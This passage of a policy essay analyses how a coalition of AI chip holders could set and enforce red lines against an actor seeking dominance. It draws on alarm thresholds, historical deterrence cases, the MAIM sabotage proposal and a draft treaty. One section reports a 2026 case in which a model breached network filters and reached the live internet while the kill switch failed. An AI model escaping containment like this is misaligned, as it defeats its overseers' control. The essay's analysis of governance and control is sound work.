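If C is 1 and H is 9, they should respond to an alarm with as little as a 10% chance of being real. The 60% that the ten holders needed earlier comes from the same formula, with their loss of 3 as C and their gain of 2 as H. When H is nine times C, they should act even on the size threshold's alarms, although only a fifth of those were real.

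The rule assumes that the response works. If the response works only with probability s, H becomes sH. With C at 1 and H at 9, the required chance rises from 10% to 18% if the response works half the time, and to 53% if it works one time in ten. A holder that doubts its allies therefore needs much better evidence about the actor.

Holders can also agree on the evidence and still split, because they have different costs:

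| Holders | C | H | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that trade little with the actor | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Three that rent its cloud services | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Three that sell it chips | 6 | 4 | 60% |

If stopping the actor takes six holders and the alarm is 20% likely to be real, only the four most willing holders want to respond, and they stay out too because they would fail by themselves. The group will not act until the chance reaches 30%, the level its sixth most willing member needs. A shared fund could lower that threshold by compensating holders for false alarms. If it covered two thirds of the loss of those renting cloud services, their C would fall to 1 and they would respond when the chance reached 12.5%. The fund should never pay more than the loss, or some holders would profit from false alarms.

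The rule shows whether a response is better than not responding, but holders may have several responses to choose from. The costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Better than nothing from | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | 0.2 | 3 | 6% | 6–21% |
| Cutting off chip supplies | 1 | 6 | 14% | 21–86% |
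| Bombing data centres | 20 | 9 | 69% | Above 86% |

Bombing is better than doing nothing once the alarm is 69% likely to be real, but cutting off chips is better than bombing until that likelihood reaches 86%. Holders that have prepared only a drastic response will either use it too early or, more likely, do nothing.

The closest equivalent of such a ladder for AI covers accidents and misuse. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into those that call for international coordination, those that call for an alert, and those that call for no international response. It uses eight criteria, including whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, go straight to international coordination even if no one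 has been hurt. The World Health Organization treats smallpox similarly, requiring notification of even a single case.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as escalations, two as alerts and three as discards. The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events but poorly on harm that builds up from many small cases, which reached the top level only after they grouped cases with a common cause. Steady harm is harder still to handle, because if it always meets the criteria, the alarm never stops and people learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering on an abnormal change in the rate of harm instead.

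An actor's growing lead is a steady condition of this kind, which is another reason to watch its chip orders for sudden jumps. But the holders should not copy the exclusions. One of the three discarded incidents was military AI targeting, which was out of scope, and a government using AI to dominate others would probably call most of what it did military.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012 President Obama told reporters that his calculus on Syria's civil war would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He called this a red line, but he did not say what amount would cross it or how the United States would respond. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. It responded by promising the rebels more military support.

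On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. Plans for a joint response collapsed within days. Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Obama, who had been preparing to strike, decided to ask Congress first. France had aircraft ready but stood them down because it would not attack alone.

The threat still led Russia to propose, while a vote in Congress was pending, that Syria give up its chemical arsenal. Syria joined the treaty banning such weapons and by mid-2014 had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, probably more than air strikes would have destroyed.

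Syrian forces then turned to chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could legally keep, although the treaty forbids using it as a weapon. International investigators later blamed the Syrian military for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, but the United States did not strike in either year. President Trump struck with 59 cruise missiles in April 2017, after another sarin attack. A year later he struck again, together with Britain and France, after an attack on the town of Douma. Investigators found that chlorine had killed dozens of people there.

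So the response to similar acts ranged from nothing to a three-country attack, depending on the gas, the number of dead and who was president. Neither the next Syrian commander nor the French government could have predicted the response from Obama's words. Leaving the response open suits a country acting alone because it keeps the president's options open, but countries that have to act together need to know what they will be doing.

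### Soldiers as a tripwire

Military planners use "tripwire" for a small force stationed where an invader would have to kill some of its soldiers. Schelling asked in *Arms and Influence* what the few thousand American troops in West Berlin could do against a Soviet attack, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths were supposed to make it impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

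Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small tripwire forces deter anyone. Such a force cannot stop a quick seizure of territory, and an attacker may expect the defender to accept the loss rather than fight a large war to reverse it. Even if troops die, the defender's leaders can still decide that revenge isn't worth it. In *The Tripwire Effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) ran survey experiments and found little sign that the deaths of American troops make Americans much more willing to go to war.

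Placing inspectors inside the actor's data centres would not ensure that the holders' governments act if the actor throws them out, either. The expulsion would be an excellent signal because everyone would see it. But a government that did not want to cut off chip sales before would not want to afterwards, and the research on soldiers suggests that outrage won't change that. Holders need a response that they have already prepared and whose consequences they can bear.

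### Sanctions that returned by themselves

In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them, so the deal let a party trigger their return by notifying the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

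Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the fifteen votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned at the end of September. The mechanism worked as its designers intended because Iran's supporters could not block it.

In practice, both restoring the UN sanctions on Iran and enforcing them depended on governments' choices. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, but the thirty-day process for restoring sanctions started only after six years of hesitation, weeks before the right to use it expired. The United States had tried to start it in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier. After the sanctions returned, Russia and China said the measures had no legal force. A rule can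 make the obligation automatic, but governments still have to stop the shipments.

Holders of AI might be able to automate that last step too. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, mention locked chips that run only while several countries keep renewing their licences. If the actor crossed the line, each country could respond by not renewing, and a nervous government would find it easier to do nothing than to give an order. This would work only if the actor had bought such chips, and every other buyer's chips could be shut off the same way.

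Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, plans for the less favourable case, in which the signatories cannot halt one another's AI development. The main reason to comply is then the damage a violation would do to the violator's reputation, which matters more if the violator still gains from trading with the rest. An actor close to dominance may expect not to need that trade for long. Reputational damage is therefore a weak response to the violation that the ten holders fear most.

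### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, a state would respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence in stages. It would first sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks on it, then strike its data centres, and might eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks's example of a red line was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

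MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the MAIM plan against seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line. Others must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and they must have the means and the will to respond. The threat must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must care about what it stands to gain or lose.

MIRI thinks the biggest problem is the line itself, because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly and a foreign government would have to judge it from outside. The plan relies on the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but a state would need to inspect before it could carry out the threat properly. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably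 damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the essay's tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence, where the line is an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. They point out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that no rival has taken down the power grid. They also say that most projections give self-improving AI months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that a rival would learn where the line was from early acts of sabotage.

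That is a reasonable defence of a threat by one superpower, because the rival only has to fear the response, but a vague line is much less useful to six holders who have to act together.

Some holders might be able to sabotage the actor by themselves, which creates the opposite danger. If each of the ten could do it, and each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid to dominate, the chance that at least one would attack is 40%. If an attack required at least six of them to agree, the chance would fall to about three in a million. Real governments share intelligence and would often be wrong together, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still a good reason to require joint decisions for anything violent.

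The alarm rule can itself push states towards striking first. If they believe that a rival's success would be a thousand times worse than a mistaken attack, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to justify attacking. AI Frontiers describes the resulting spiral, in which each side fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack earlier, and both understand this. Part of the answer is to estimate the harm of a mistaken attack honestly. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might lead to a nuclear war, which would make C enormous as well.

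The plan also requires security at AI projects to be neither too weak nor too strong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. If projects became very hard to sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. An aspiring dominant actor could bring this about by spending heavily on security, and those holding the red line could hardly object to a company protecting its models from thieves.

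### A treaty that permits attacks

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the use of force, under the name "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state its target, its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

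A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for members to wait for a ruling before using force. They include the article on force because they think a deterrent works better when everyone can read it, and because writing it down lets them set limits, such as barring members from using an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

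The draft treaty is aimed at superintelligence and would work much less well against domination. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block one on its own soil. The treaty's technical body also passes everything it learns to both. Scher and colleagues chose this design because they think no agreement would work without those two countries, and they are probably right. But if one of the two were the aspiring dominant actor, the other members would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a superpower.

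### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026, both times over safety. It acted as developer, inspector and judge, but the pauses are rare examples of a leading developer halting after a warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons for the company's slowdown in August, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A threshold that OpenAI had declared in advance therefore contributed to the pause but did not determine it. OpenAI acted before it had settled whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and its framework requires safeguards at that level, not such a pause.

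Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that came with the announcement. Monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This is a sensible use of the alarm rule, because a short pause does little harm and staff don't have to be convinced that anything is wrong before they pause.

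On 20 September, a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached the live internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. Under the August rule, staff should have stopped it within an hour of detection. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed.

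OpenAI then did more than the rule required and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that its safety case, the argument that the work was safe enough to continue, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

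The broken assumption worked rather like a tripwire, because OpenAI had written it down beforehand and it was either true or false. However, no published number caused that second pause, and the wider halt was a decision, not an automatic result. The ten holders could list their own assumptions about an actor, for example that it has no undeclared data centres, and agree to respond if any of them proves false.

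In the September episode, though, the alarm worked but the automatic response didn't, which shows the danger of trusting a mechanism that nobody has tested. Holders that plan to cut off chips or cloud services at a set moment would need to rehearse the cutoff, at least on a small scale, and have people ready to do by hand whatever the system fails to do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The second test was closer to the holders' problem because it set a powerful government against one company while that company's rivals looked on. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either prohibited use, and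 that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

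Anthropic's limits were predeclared, public and fairly clear, and it accepted a heavy loss to keep them, but they weren't backed by any promise from the other companies. OpenAI said that its agreement contained the same two limits, that the government should offer the same terms to everyone, and that Anthropic did not deserve the label. Even on OpenAI's account, it took the business while its competitor was being punished. Cason and Mui's experiments would lead us to expect this, since the player whom the ruler pays seldom resists.

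Besides the open letter from Google and OpenAI staff, more than thirty people at the two companies backed Anthropic in a court filing. Microsoft also supported it in court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But Anthropic's supporters offered only speech and legal argument. No rival refused a contract, which is the one thing that would have left the Pentagon without a substitute. If the four suppliers had agreed beforehand not to replace any of them punished for these two limits, OpenAI could not have replaced Anthropic without breaking a promise. Antitrust lawyers might have objected to the agreement, so the companies would probably have needed a government's permission.

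### Promising restraint

A threat to respond if the actor crosses the line deters it only if it believes the holders will otherwise leave it alone. Suppose that staying below the line is worth 4 to the actor and dominance is worth 10, and that a response has a 70% chance of stopping it and leaving it with nothing. Crossing is then worth 3 on average, so the actor stays below. But if it thinks the holders are more than 25% likely to attack anyway, staying below is worth less than 3, and crossing becomes the better choice.

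Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged. This is a serious problem for a line that forbids the whole programme. A line at 40% of the world's chips avoids most of this problem, because an actor that stops at 39% keeps a very large business.

*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two problems with a leading state's promises of this kind that also apply to a coalition's. Power may shift, so a promise that suits the holders today may no longer suit them once the actor has surrendered its chips. The people in charge or their aims may also change, which the paper calls a type shift. Syria's experience under two American presidents shows how large such a change can be. The paper suggests that a state, besides tying its own hands, could remove its ability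 to break the promise. The holders could, for example, put what the actor surrendered in a neutral country, where none of them could use the chips.

Two proposals from RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the systems that AI depends on harder to cripple, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War. The alarm rule shows why resilience might make the holders less quick to act. If better defences cut the harm of ignoring a real alarm from 9 to 3, the holders can wait until the alarm is 25% likely to be real instead of 10%. But defences that protect the actor also weaken the response, so the holders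 would want resilience for themselves and inspections for the actor.

The coalition could itself become dominant if its members kept the chips they seized. If six holders with 36% of the world's chips seized the actor's 40%, they would control 76%. They could guard against this in the original agreement by promising to destroy the excess chips, or to return them once the actor was below the red line and had accepted inspection. If a holder refused to sign such a clause, the others would have reason to suspect that it wanted to keep the chips.
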